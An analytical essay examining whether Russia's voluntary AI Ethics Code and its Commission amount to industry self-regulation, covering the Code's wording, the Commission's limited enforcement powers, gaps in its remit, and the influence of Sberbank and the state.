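# Does Russia's AI Ethics Code Commission amount to industry self-regulation?

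## What are the Code and its Commission?

Russia's AI Ethics Code is a voluntary set of principles for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence for civilian purposes. Large companies, universities and research institutes signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021, and more than a thousand other organisations have joined since. A Commission implements the Code. Employees of the signatories elect its members, and the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies, runs its office.

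People disagree about what sort of arrangement this is. On the Commission's website, *AI Ethics Code*, AI Alliance Russia offers signatories a place in "the country's largest institute for self-regulation in the field of AI" and describes the Code as nonbinding. Critics see a list of principles that nobody can enforce. Some of the doubt came from within the industry. On the day of the signing, Anna Serebryanikova, president of the Big Data Association, told the state news agency TASS (2021) that the declaration had to lead to working processes inside companies and government, although she too called self-regulation an important instrument.

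Whether the Commission amounts to self-regulation depends largely on how the term is defined. In self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules, monitors its members and penalises those who break the rules. In co-regulation, the state and the industry share the writing, monitoring or enforcement. Soft law means written norms that guide conduct but that no court will enforce, whoever wrote them. A soft-law code can therefore also be self-regulation, but it need not be. Speakers at a meeting of signatories in July 2024 seemed to treat the two as much the same when they credited "soft regulation or self-regulation" with letting Russian AI develop quickly, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024).

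Four questions distinguish these cases: who writes the rules, who monitors compliance, who can penalise a breach, and how independent the overseeing body is of the organisations it oversees. An industry that only writes principles has not yet regulated anything. Independence matters because a body with formal powers to monitor and penalise may still answer to the firms it oversees.

### How the Code came about

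The AI Alliance is two years older than the Code. Herman Gref, chief executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, announced it on 8 November 2019 at the AI Journey forum. TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO* lists six members: Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (now VK), the oil company Gazprom Neft, the mobile operator MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investment fund. The Ministry of Economic Development was to supervise the project. TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance* reports that the members signed the founding agreement at the same forum. The Alliance was legally registered as an association by 1 December 2020, the date of a press release that lists the same six founders, AI Alliance Russia's *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (2020).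 In an interview that AI Alliance Russia republished, Kirill Bulatov, then its head, said that the member companies funded its whole budget and that it took no state money.

Kommersant (2021) reported that only three Russian companies, Sberbank, Yandex and the software firm ABBYY, had their own AI ethics codes before the national code appeared. The push for a national code came from the state. According to HSE University, a Moscow university that took part in the work, a deputy prime minister said that in December 2020 President Vladimir Putin had entrusted the AI community with drafting one. The state's AI strategy to 2030 and the federal project on artificial intelligence also provided for such a code. Kommersant names the AI Alliance and the Analytical Center, a government think tank, as drafters.

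The drafters held expert and public discussions of the text in 2021, including sessions at the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament) and the Civic Chamber (a consultative body). AI Alliance Russia credits the Presidential Administration and the Ministry of Economic Development with supporting the work. Sergey Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy head, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko attended the signing.

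The companies had their own reasons for backing the Code. Vyacheslav Nikolaev, the head of MTS, said at the forum that business needed to restrain itself without waiting for binding regulation. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, said the Code would help developers avoid repeating known mistakes and let companies tell the public "we are good". Industries often regulate themselves to avoid legislation, so neither remark is damning. But the first of the four tests gives a mixed result, because the industry did not write the rules alone. The state asked for the Code, and a government body helped write it.

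### What the wording demands

The 2021 text, AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, has two sections. Section 1 sets out principles under six headings, including the priority of human interests, human responsibility for what AI systems do, and truthful information about their capabilities and risks. Section 2 covers joining the Code and implementing it.

How strict a clause is depends largely on its verb. The Code uses "must" most often for what the law already requires of signatories, such as complying with Russian legislation in general and personal data law in particular. A few "must" clauses add to the law, for instance by requiring organisations to use an AI system only for its stated purpose. Most clauses specific to AI ethics use "should" or "are encouraged".

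Under the Code's clause on discrimination, signatories should take measures to verify that their algorithms and datasets "do not intentionally discriminate". They are also encouraged to create and apply tools that detect discrimination by race, gender, political views and other traits. Rules that openly treat groups of users differently for the purpose of segmentation do not count as discrimination. The word "intentionally" leaves a lot of discrimination out of the first provision. Krainov himself pointed out at the forum that discriminatory results often have nothing to do with a developer's prejudice and come from correlations in the training data that the developer cannot see. The Code only encourages signatories to address this more common problem.

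The Code's wording on outside scrutiny is weaker still. It encourages risk assessment of critical applications "in special cases" by a neutral third party or an authorised official body. The assessment must not harm the system's performance or information security, and it must protect the developer's intellectual property and trade secrets. A developer that doesn't want an outside assessor can therefore usually find a reason to refuse one.

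The Code encourages signatories to tell users that they are interacting with AI when the interaction affects their rights and critical areas of their lives, and to let them end it. The Commission has since taken a position on how widely this should apply. In the FAQ on its site, AI Alliance Russia calls disclosure desirable but opposes a universal requirement, because in many situations it may be unjustified or the use of AI may be obvious.

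One clause gives the state a role by stating that the use of "strong" AI, meaning a general system able to think and decide for itself, "should be under the control of the state". This is an odd provision for a code that an industry supposedly wrote for itself. The edition for foreign signatories, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, keeps the clause but replaces "strong" with "general". It also replaces references to Russian law with "national legislation" and drops the request that signatories take "national priorities" into account when they promote AI.

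Joining is voluntary, and a signatory agrees to follow the Code's recommendations. The one inducement is that, under Section 2, joining and following the Code "may be taken into account" when an organisation receives support measures. The text does not specify who would give this support or how anyone would check whether the organisation had followed the Code.

### From signatory to Supervisory Board

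The 2021 text left most of the institutional arrangements open. The signatories' representatives created the Commission at a general meeting on 30 May 2022 (AI Alliance Russia, *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia*, 2022). The Commission's Regulation, available as AI Alliance Russia's *Положение о Комиссии по реализации Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2023), dates from the same month and sets up a four-link chain.

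To join the Code, an organisation sends a declaration to the AI Alliance on paper, by email or through a web form. It becomes a signatory once the Commission approves it. The Regulation does not provide for inspecting or testing the organisation's AI systems at this stage, though the Commission may call for further discussion of a doubtful applicant.

The signatory then appoints an ethics officer, ideally immediately and otherwise within two months. The officer introduces the Code inside the organisation, represents it at meetings and gives the Commission information as far as confidentiality allows. Under AI Alliance Russia's draft model rules, *Типовое положение об Уполномоченном по этике искусственного интеллекта* (2023), the officer is an employee of the signatory.

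The officers meet about once a year. They approve the Regulation and elect the Commission and its chair for two-year terms, with no limit on re-election. The Commission must have an odd number of members, at least seven, with the number from business balanced against the number from scientific and public organisations. It meets at least once a quarter and decides by simple majority. It can request information from signatories, set up working groups, and propose changes to the Code or to legislation. As secretariat, the AI Alliance organises the meetings, keeps the minutes, conducts the votes and maintains the register of signatories.

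A Supervisory Board sits above the Commission and is responsible for coordinating state authorities, business, developers, experts and religious representatives. The Commission sends it an annual report on how signatories are carrying out the Code, along with any proposals to expel a signatory. The Board has its own rules.

On paper, the arrangement goes beyond what a statement of principles would need. It includes elections, a register, a reporting line and a working group responsible for developing compliance criteria and assessing signatories against them.

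### What the Commission has published

Most of the Commission's output is guidance. Its early recommendations dealt with self-driving cars and the "trolley problem", the question of whom a vehicle should endanger when some harm is unavoidable. Others cover AI in digital services, the transparency of algorithms, and digital simulations of people. For example, the Commission presents its transparency recommendations of November 2023, AI Alliance Russia's *Прозрачность алгоритмов искусственного интеллекта и информационных систем на их основе* (2023), as a summary of its members' experience and views. They cover what a developer should disclose at the outset, what it should add as new information emerges, and what it should tell prospective customers who are judging whether the system is suitable.

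The largest publication is AI Alliance Russia's *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), compiled by the Commission's chair, Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank. It covers 42 issues, including data privacy, digital imitations and responsibility for the use of AI. More than 90 experts contributed, according to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025). Companies have also signed separate declarations on generative AI, the responsible export of AI and general-purpose robots.

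Codes for particular sectors are more recent. A code for healthcare existed by mid-2025, and a draft for education followed that November. The draft, AI Alliance Russia's *Проект Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта в образовании* (2025), calls for a procedure by which qualified assessors would judge whether an AI system in teaching is worthwhile, effective and ethically acceptable. In finance, the regulator wrote its own text. Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) announced an advisory code under which clients should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to refuse. This code is no more binding than the Commission's documents, but it goes further than the 2021 Code on disclosure and refusal.

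### Counting the signatories

About 30 organisations had joined by 10 November 2021. Chernyshenko had hoped for up to 100 more companies by the end of that year, but the Alliance counted only just over four dozen signatories in May 2022. It counted more than 200 during 2023, and by July 2024 there were over 380, from 21 jurisdictions. On 18 September 2024, 423 organisations joined at a technology congress, more than doubling the total to 820. The total passed 900 by mid-2025, and the Commission's website showed 1,294 in April 2026.

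AI Alliance Russia's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) explains the jump in signatories in September 2024. At the signing, the Alliance for the first time admitted "associate signatories", organisations that came in through two trade associations, RUSSOFT and the Association of Laboratories for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. Only ten Russian organisations signed separately. An associate signatory declares adherence to the Code but has no part in the system of ethics officers or in the Commission's work. If nearly all the newcomers had this status, as seems likely, about half of the 820 signatories had no vote.

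The published lists of names support this. The numbering in the October 2025 list, AI Alliance Russia's *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ* (2025), ends at 453, and a separate list of foreign signatories, AI Alliance Russia's *Иностранные подписанты* (2025), reached 84 that June. Together they come to well under half of the total on the website six months later. Each of the two trade associations is listed as a single entry, so their member companies probably account for much of the gap. The main list is also mixed. It includes Sberbank and Yandex, but also a planetarium and a puppet theatre in Volgograd and two sole traders, and Rosatom's Technical Academy appears twice.

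At the September 2024 ceremony, Irina Rukavishnikova, a member of the Federation Council, argued that the growing number of participants makes the Code's norms universal, and that these norms may become the basis for federal laws. The count is weak support for her argument because it only measures how many organisations have declared agreement with the Code, either directly or through an association. It doesn't show how many of them build AI, or whether any have changed their conduct since signing.

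## What can the Commission do about a breach, and whose conduct is beyond its reach?

The Commission's strongest response to a breach is to propose that the Supervisory Board expel the signatory. It cannot fine anyone, order compensation or inspect a company's systems. Its remit excludes military AI, matters the law already regulates, and the conduct of state bodies.

### The route of a complaint

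On the Commission's homepage, AI Alliance Russia invites anyone who has come across an unethical use of AI to fill in a form, and promises a review and a reply. The form also takes general questions about AI ethics.

The Commission's Regulation provides little basis for the form. AI Alliance Russia lists eleven specific functions in the Regulation, and handling complaints from the public is not one of them, although a catch-all item covers anything else needed to implement the Code. The Regulation sets no deadline for dealing with a complaint, gives the complainant no right to a hearing, and does not oblige the Commission to open a case.

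If the Commission takes up a complaint against a signatory, it can ask the signatory's ethics officer for information. The officer may withhold anything confidential, and the Regulation does not name anyone who could overrule a claim of confidentiality. If an officer repeatedly withholds information without good reason, the AI Alliance, as secretariat, may ask the signatory to appoint a different officer. The signatory can ignore that request too, and the Regulation sets no specific consequence for doing so.

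The working group on effectiveness is responsible for judging the signatory's compliance. In April 2026 the AI Alliance Russia homepage listed six members of this group, or one for every 200-odd signatories. The members also have jobs elsewhere, including at Sberbank and the Skolkovo Foundation. They would probably have to rely on what signatories report about themselves, since the Regulation does not provide for audits, site visits or technical tests.

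If the Commission concludes that a signatory has violated the Code, it can prepare a proposal to expel that signatory. This takes a simple majority of the votes cast, with at least half the members taking part, and the chair's approval. The Regulation requires members to vote on every agenda item, with no exception for a member whose employer is accused.

The proposal then goes to the Supervisory Board. The Regulation leaves open how the Board decides and whether the accused signatory can respond.

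The last step is removal from the register of signatories. One ground for removal is a violation of the Code, and another is a failure to meet its requirements, "confirmed by the Commission". The second ground doesn't mention the Board, so the Commission may be able to remove a signatory on its own authority. The AI Alliance must publish a new signatory's details within one working day, but no rule requires it to announce or explain a removal. The Regulation doesn't prevent an expelled organisation from applying again.

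### What expulsion would cost

Expulsion is therefore a sanction, but most companies would lose little by it. AI Alliance Russia's presentation for prospective signatories lists the benefits of joining, which include an entry in the official register, news of events and a part in developing guidelines. An expelled company would lose these, and any employee it had on the Commission would automatically lose their seat.

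The company might also lose any advantage it had in obtaining support measures. This is the only loss that plausibly involves money, and its size depends on the bodies that give out the support. The clause has no effect if nobody checks the register, but if a ministry refused grants to expelled companies, the Commission would gain considerable power without any change to the Code.

Expulsion could also damage a company's reputation if people heard about it. The homepage carries nearly fifty news items going back to 2021, about half of which announce new signatories. None reports an expulsion or a finding that a signatory broke the Code, and the page shows no annual report on compliance. This is weak evidence that no expulsion has happened, because the Commission has no duty to publish its findings or the annual report.

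Rewards are more visible. Under the Regulation, the Commission can recommend leading organisations to the Board for recognition, and the homepage mentions two AI ethics award ceremonies.

### The same complaint under Russia's law on self-regulation

Russia's Federal Law 315-FZ of 2007, on self-regulatory organisations, defines self-regulation as independent activity in which businesses or professionals set standards for their own work and monitor compliance with them. The details below come from the version in force in June 2021, four months before the Code was signed.

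To qualify as a self-regulatory organisation, a non-profit needs at least 25 businesses or 100 professionals as members, standards that bind all of them, and an entry in a state register. It also needs separate bodies for monitoring and discipline. Membership is voluntary unless another federal law makes it compulsory. Joining the Code is also voluntary, but its signatories accept recommendations rather than binding rules.

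Under this law, every member faces a routine inspection at least once every three years, and a complaint can lead to an unscheduled one. The member must provide the information required for the inspection. To protect confidential information, the law makes the organisation and its staff responsible for any leak, whereas the Commission's Regulation allows the company to withhold the material.

If the inspection finds a violation, the case goes to the disciplinary body, which must invite the complainant and the accused member to its meeting. It can order the member to fix the problem by a deadline, issue a warning, impose a fine or, with 75 per cent of the votes, recommend expulsion. The organisation sends the decision to both sides within two working days and publishes inspection results and any penalties. An expelled member can appeal to a court.

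The law also requires financial cover for harm to customers. An organisation can either insure each member for at least 30,000 roubles a year (roughly 400 dollars at 2021 exchange rates) or set up a compensation fund with at least 3,000 roubles from each member. These minimums would do little for anyone who suffered serious harm, although other federal laws can set different requirements.

The two systems differ more in their inspections and range of penalties. A body that can only expel members has no proportionate response to a moderate breach. It must either expel a member it would rather keep or settle for an informal conversation, and a body that wants to recruit signatories will usually choose the conversation.

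The 2007 law would be an awkward fit for the Code because it is meant for members of a single industry, market or profession, while the Code's signatories come from many. Inspectors would also find it hard to test a company against broad ethical principles. The Commission does not claim on its homepage to have the legal status of a self-regulatory organisation. But it could have adopted parts of the model without that status, such as hearing complainants and publishing decisions, which would need no new law.

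### Change without penalties

Companies sometimes change their conduct without any threat of punishment. *Governing AI through interaction* (Papyshev, 2024) examines how this happens in Russia, using fifty interviews with people involved in AI governance. Its six case studies cover one principle each: privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight, social impact and accuracy.

Papyshev describes a feedback loop in which a company first turns a general principle into its own working practice and plans. Unforeseen events, which Papyshev calls "situated actions", then show where the plans do not work. The company's responses to these events gradually become routine, and the routine changes how its staff understand the original principle.

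Suppose a bank promises human oversight of automated loan refusals and asks its employees to review them. The employees fall behind and begin to approve refusals without reading them. The bank then limits how many cases one person may review in a day, and the limit becomes standard procedure. Human oversight now has a more exact meaning at that bank than in the Code, and no outside body had to threaten a penalty.

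If this account is right, the Code could influence companies even if the Commission never expels anyone. One of the Commission's working groups collects good practice from across the AI system life cycle, so one company's routine could spread to others.

However, case studies of this kind cannot show how often companies improve their conduct, or whether the Code caused an improvement. Customers, existing law or the engineers' judgement might have had the same effect. A routine can also become laxer over time. The bank in the example could have decided that an unread approval counts as a review. And the loop depends on the company noticing a problem, which is less likely when the person harmed has no contact with the company.

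### Military AI and matters already covered by law

AI Alliance Russia limits the recommendations in the Code's edition for foreign signatories to AI systems used "exclusively for civil" purposes. Read literally, this wording leaves out weapons and any system with both civilian and military uses, such as image-recognition software used by both farms and the army.

The Commission deals only with civil uses of AI. Military exemptions are common, and the EU's AI Act has one, but in Russia the exempt area is large and probably growing. Ignatov and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia’s securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, report that the 2025 budget proposal raised military spending by 25 per cent, to 13.5 trillion roubles, and cut civilian research by a quarter. They expect part of the extra military money to go to AI. Martynova and Shcherbovich (2024), in *Digital transformation in Russia*, describe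 AI governance as increasingly important for both civil and military applications.

In the 2021 text, AI Alliance Russia also limits the Code to ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not currently regulate. This is sensible, since voluntary rules are most useful where no binding ones exist, but it means that the Code covers less whenever parliament passes a law on AI. This has begun to happen with liability. Ignatov and Kerimi mention a July 2024 law that requires AI developers to insure against harm from their products.

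The restriction also gives the Commission the least reason to enforce the Code's strictest clauses, those that say "must", because most of them repeat existing legal duties. A signatory that mishandled personal data, for example, would violate one of these clauses, but the law already regulates personal data, so the Commission could reasonably decline the case and refer the complainant to the state regulator.

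### Police, courts and other state bodies

Under clause 1.4 of the Regulation, the Commission does not consider how executive, legislative or judicial bodies, supervisory agencies or the Bank of Russia implement the Code. Yet on the homepage, AI Alliance Russia lists "the Government" first among those to whom the Code is addressed.

The task of the working group on AI in justice, for example, is to form the Commission's position on the use of AI in the justice system. Its members include someone from the city court in Blagoveshchensk, in Russia's Far East. The group can recommend how courts should use AI, but the Commission could not consider a complaint about a court that ignored the recommendation.

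This exclusion covers a good deal of everyday life. Martynova and Shcherbovich describe how the Russian government has been digitising public services and introducing algorithms into them. Someone who believed an agency's algorithm had wrongly refused them a benefit would have to look for help outside the Commission.

The stakes are higher in policing. *Human Rights and New Technology in Russia* (2023), a joint submission to the UN human rights chief, describes a lack of any standards for applying new technologies in Russia. It comes from OVD-Info, which monitors political persecution, and Roskomsvoboda, which campaigns for digital rights. They find violations especially common in facial recognition, online censorship and the filtering of internet traffic. If they are right, these are the sort of gaps the Code exists to fill. But Clause 1.4 excludes such uses from the Commission's remit whenever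 a state body is responsible for them.

Both organisations are advocacy groups, but less than two months later the European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about a single case. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison. The figure held a banner about Kotov's prosecution. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

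Glukhin argued that the police had used facial recognition both to identify him from the pictures and to find him through the metro's cameras. He could not easily prove it, because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (4 July 2023), the Court accepted his account and held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It also had strong doubts about the quality of the domestic law, which allowed, in very broad terms, the processing of biometric data in connection with the administration of justice. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the Court's parent organisation, and under a 2022 law its authorities do not carry out judgments the Court has made since then, including this one.

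The arrest took place two years before the Code existed, so the Commission could not have acted on it. It could do little more today, because Clause 1.4 excludes the police, who are an executive body. The clause also excludes the court that imposed the fine and Roskomnadzor, the state agency that supervises communications and personal data.

The Commission could, however, ask the company that supplied the software what it had done to prevent misuse, if that company had signed the Code. The company might reply that its contract with the police was confidential. The facial recognition developer VisionLabs has an employee in the working group on justice, so the Commission has at least some contact with this part of the industry.

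Excluding the police fits the idea of self-regulation, in which an industry oversees only itself. No industry body supervises the police, in Russia or anywhere else, and it would be strange to expect this one to. But the exclusion limits what the Code's supporters can claim for it. Although the Code covers the whole field of AI and addresses government as well as business, it provides no means of dealing with some of the uses that most threaten people's rights.

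### Security agencies and the companies they deal with

State bodies also influence what companies do with AI. Ignatov and Kerimi analyse Russian AI policy using securitisation theory, which studies how governments present an issue as a threat to justify extraordinary measures. They examined eight components of a country's control over its AI, from data governance to electricity supply. By early 2025, security concerns had fully taken over all but two, the governance of algorithms and the legal framework for AI. They expected these two to follow.

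They particularly emphasize the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and Roskomnadzor, and argue that both agencies influence AI governance beyond their basic responsibilities. Their evidence for the powers these agencies already hold is stronger than their forecast about the future AI law, since they had only what they call "scarce insights" into a draft. Ignatov works at a Russian state academy, so the view comes partly from inside Russia.

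Russian internet companies should give security agencies access to user data only with a court's authorisation, but according to Ignatov and Kerimi, independent media frequently report that platforms such as VK hand it over after just a phone call. Such disclosures fall outside the Code because the law already regulates access to personal data, although clause 1.4 would not obviously exclude them, since the conduct is the company's own. Even if the Commission took the case, it would have to ask the company about its dealings with a security agency, and the company could refuse to answer, citing confidentiality.

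## Who controls the Commission: the industry, its largest companies or the state?

No company has more than one seat on the Commission, so Sberbank and Yandex cannot control it by voting. Sberbank still has more influence than any other signatory. Its employees serve as the Commission's chair and executive secretary, and one of its top executives chairs the board of the AI Alliance, which runs the Commission's office. The Russian state owns most of Sberbank, so the bank's influence is not simply the industry's.

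### Seats and votes

Some people in the Russian technology industry complain that two companies dominate AI policy. Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software group InfoWatch and a prominent lobbyist for the IT sector, said that the AI law of July 2026 would in effect cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). She was talking about the law, but there is reason to suspect the same of the Commission, and the obvious way to test this is to look at who its members are.

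In April 2026 the AI Alliance Russia homepage named 23 people, 22 of them with a vote. The table groups them by main employer.

| Type of employer | Members | State-owned or state-founded |
|---|---|---|
| Companies (9) | Neznamov (Sberbank), Krainov (Yandex), Bokova (MTS), Oganesyan (VimpelCom, known as Beeline), Begaev (INSEK), Nemeshev (LANIT-TERKOM), Pomerantsev (Globus IT), Vorobiov (Newdiamed), Natenzon (FtisisBioMed) | Sberbank |
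| Industry associations (3) | Kulbyatsky (AI Alliance), Votyakov (RUSSOFT), Byrdin (Internet Video Association) | None, though state-owned firms helped found the AI Alliance |
| Universities (6) | Abramova (MGIMO), Arkhipov (St Petersburg State), Koroteev (Financial University), Ugleva (HSE), Chirva (ITMO), Kladko (Neimark) | All except Neimark, an autonomous non-profit |
| Other bodies (4) | Avakyan (the Russian bar), Izrailit (Skolkovo Foundation), Kuleshov (Center for Global IT Cooperation), Reshetnikov (a Moscow health department centre) | Skolkovo and the Moscow centre |
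| Government (1, no vote) | Astakhov (Analytical Center) | Yes |

Companies and their associations therefore have 12 votes, and universities and other bodies have 10, which is close to the balance the Commission's Regulation requires. This split depends on counting trade associations as business, which seems right, since they represent companies. Sberbank, Yandex, MTS and the AI Alliance itself have four votes between them.

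At least eight of the 22 voting members work for organisations that the state owns or founded, and Sberbank is the only company among them. A professor at a state university doesn't necessarily vote as a ministry would like. But MGIMO belongs to the Foreign Ministry and the Financial University to the government, so their staff would have reason to be careful on a sensitive question.

Business holds a larger share of the Commission's votes than it did after the last announced election. AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission for the Implementation* (2024) lists 16 voting members, six of whom came from companies or trade associations. By April 2026, one of the 16 had left and seven people had joined. Six of the seven came from business: MTS, Beeline, INSEK, LANIT-TERKOM, RUSSOFT and the AI Alliance. The Alliance, which keeps the Commission's minutes and runs its ballots, now also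 has a vote.

It isn't clear whether the ethics officers elected the seven. AI Alliance Russia's Regulation gives the Commission the power to change its own membership. The head of every working group also becomes a member automatically, so the Commission can add seats by creating working groups.

The elections look fairly egalitarian on paper. The Regulation does not weight votes by an organisation's size, so Sberbank's officer presumably has the same vote as the officer of the puppet theatre in Volgograd. Candidates apply to the AI Alliance. When the Alliance announced the July 2024 result, which returned Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank as chair, it gave no vote counts and named no losing candidates, so it is unclear whether there were more candidates than places.

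The two-year terms from that election ended in July 2026. The Alliance does not appear to have announced another vote since. If it has not held one, the chair and members are serving past their terms, which the Regulation does not provide for.

### Sberbank's other sources of influence

The chair has considerable power. Neznamov sets the agenda, decides how and when the Commission meets, and chooses which questions go to a remote ballot. Every decision also needs the chair's approval, and the Regulation provides no way to override a refusal. Read literally, the Regulation gives the chair a veto, which would also apply to a complaint about Sberbank.

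Neznamov also belongs to four of the seven working groups, including the one that assesses whether signatories comply with the Code. Employees of Sberbank or its subsidiaries sit on five of the groups, and Yandex employees sit on three. Alexander Krainov of Yandex heads the group on best practices, which decides whether a practice should go into the Code. Krainov was also scientific editor of AI Alliance Russia's White Paper, which Neznamov compiled. Sofia Fokina of Sberbank, another of the paper's editors, is the Commission's executive secretary, according to AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council*. Neznamov and Fokina are two of the three Russian members of the Commission's International Expert Council, which has 40 members from 23 countries.

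There is an innocent explanation for much of this. Sberbank has a centre for "human-centric" AI, which Neznamov heads, whereas a medical software firm may not have anyone who can spend a week drafting recommendations. In voluntary bodies, the members with staff to spare usually do the work. But whoever drafts a document has a large say in what it contains, and most signatories will see only the finished version.

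The bank also has influence over the secretariat. Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future* names Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, as chairman of the AI Alliance's supervisory board, which is separate from the Supervisory Board above the Commission. In December 2024 he told Reuters that the EU and China were putting too many obstacles in the way of AI developers and that Russia would take a different approach (Brussels Signal, *EU overregulation gives edge to Russian AI, Moscow bank boss says*, 2024). The AI Alliance (2026) describes itself as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption of AI across the economy. An organisation with that purpose can run elections and keep minutes, but it has little reason to look for breaches.

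Sberbank's leading role is older than the Code. *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021) describes how the government had the bank draft the AI "roadmap", a plan for investment in the technology, then the national AI strategy, and then the federal project that set targets and funding for the strategy. By February 2020 the roadmap projected spending of 244 billion roubles, of which Sberbank offered to provide 112 billion. Almost 55 billion would go on AI for the bank's own business, so Sberbank was helping to plan a national programme in which its own modernisation counted as progress.

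According to Petrella and colleagues, the Kremlin chose Sberbank partly because it trusted the bank's loyalty and admired how it had modernised. They also suggest that some officials may have wanted to keep the military and security services from controlling AI investment.

Their account of Yandex is different. The company contributed to the national strategy but did not apply to draft a roadmap, even though it was Russia's leading technology firm. The Kremlin distrusted it because it was private, had American directors and was registered in the Netherlands. In 2019 a bill to cap foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20 per cent threatened its business in Russia. The bill was dropped after Yandex accepted a foundation to represent the Kremlin's interests, with two board seats and the power to block the sale of more than 10 per cent of Yandex's shares.

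Grouping Sberbank and Yandex together is misleading, because the state chose Sberbank as its planner, while Yandex had to make concessions to keep operating. The evidence stops in 2020, and relations between Yandex and the Kremlin have probably improved since. But some of the difference in rank remains in the Commission, which Sberbank chairs, while Yandex heads one working group.

### How the state takes part

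The Commission's non-voting observer, Sergey Astakhov of the Analytical Center, is the only person on it who directly represents the federal government. The chair may invite other officials to meetings, and officials can join working groups.

The Supervisory Board would be the natural place for stronger state control. Besides its say over expulsions, it can recommend observers, call for extraordinary meetings of the Commission and discuss doubtful applicants. But the Commission's homepage names none of the Board's members, and its news items mention no Board meetings, so it is impossible to tell whether the Board quietly directs the Commission or has little role in practice. The lack of any reported Board decision in four years makes the second more likely.

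A newer body, the Advisory Council on AI ethics, has published its membership. Its 30 members are all 22 voting members of the Commission, the Commission's executive secretary, and seven people from religious organisations. Five of the seven are connected with the Russian Orthodox Church, one is a mufti and one a rabbi. The rabbi, Aaron Gurevich, also sits on public councils attached to the interior and defence ministries. The public can send the Council questions about the moral side of technology. The Council may bring in views that engineers and lawyers would miss, but it cannot act as an independent check on the Commission because the Commission's own members hold more than two thirds of the Council's seats.

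Ministers promote the Code much more visibly than they supervise it. On 14 September 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko quoted it in a lecture at an international youth festival, saying that people must remain responsible for decisions based on AI's recommendations. The state broadcaster RT (2026) covered the lecture. The Foreign Ministry has hosted a Commission meeting, and the homepage also reports a memorandum on AI ethics with Iran and a presentation to Uzbekistan's advisory council on AI.

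Neznamov, who chairs the Commission, and two Sberbank colleagues, Chache and Churilova, explain in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025) that the revised national AI strategy of February 2024 includes promoting Russian technologies and ethical standards abroad. A minister's endorsement doesn't prove that the government controls the Commission, but the Code has become part of Russia's foreign policy, which is rare for a trade code. The government therefore has an interest in the Code's reputation and in how many foreign organisations sign it.

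In finance, the Bank of Russia issued its own advisory code in July 2025, so the state did not leave the sector to the Commission. After a consultation on AI in the financial market, the central bank concluded in *AI in finance* (2026) that soft regulation would be one of the two main lines of development. It believes the market already follows its code, and it plans to collect examples of good practice.

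The central bank also licenses and inspects banks, so a bank will probably take the central bank's advice more seriously than advice from a commission on which its own employees sit. Sberbank, the Commission's most influential signatory, is also supervised by the central bank and must satisfy this state regulator in its main business, whatever the Commission recommends.

### The regulatory gift

*The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (Papyshev and Yarime, 2022) is the most detailed research on how this arrangement arose. It draws on fifty interviews with policymakers, AI company representatives and academics in Russia. Papyshev's later case studies of company practice also used fifty interviews, probably the same ones, so the two works should not count as independent evidence.

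Papyshev and Yarime found that large Russian technology companies strongly influenced how the regulatory regime formed. The companies saw a chance to avoid oversight and "washed out" concrete regulatory measures from the policy, leaving unenforceable ethical principles that the industry would apply to itself.

The government accepted this because it was lifting regulatory barriers for local IT firms, as part of a protectionist strategy to make the sector resistant to sanctions. It also believed the public would gain more from domestic innovation than from consumer protection. Papyshev and Yarime therefore call the outcome a regulatory gift, meaning that the government deliberately relaxed regulation in what it believed was the public interest. They warn that the gift can harm the public by allowing ethics washing, in which a firm points to its principles while carrying on as before.

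The two parts of this account are slightly inconsistent. The companies would hardly have needed to remove measures from the policy if the government wanted to make them a gift, and if they did need to, somebody in government must have wanted those measures. The most likely explanation is that officials disagreed, or that the government had decided to regulate lightly and let the companies settle how lightly.

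Other evidence supports the idea of a gift. Petrella and colleagues saw little visible cooperation within the AI Alliance in its first year but credit it with one success, its lobbying for regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, the government exempts chosen companies from certain rules while they test a technology. Parliament passed the sandbox law in July 2020. By 2025 there were 16 sandboxes, according to Neznamov and colleagues, including one for Yandex's driverless cars, and participants could process anonymised personal data without people's consent. Neznamov and colleagues also cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35 to 22 per cent between 2021 and 2023. A government centre and a polling organisation carried out the 2023 survey, so the figures call for some caution, but we would expect such a fall if the state was removing barriers.

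This favourable treatment has come with conditions, however. In July 2023 parliament required online services to disclose their use of recommendation algorithms and publish information about them. This affects the large internet companies that are said to have escaped oversight. The July 2024 law requires companies in the sandboxes to have insurance and provides for a commission to investigate any harm they cause. If companies controlled AI policy outright, they would have had little reason to let either law pass.

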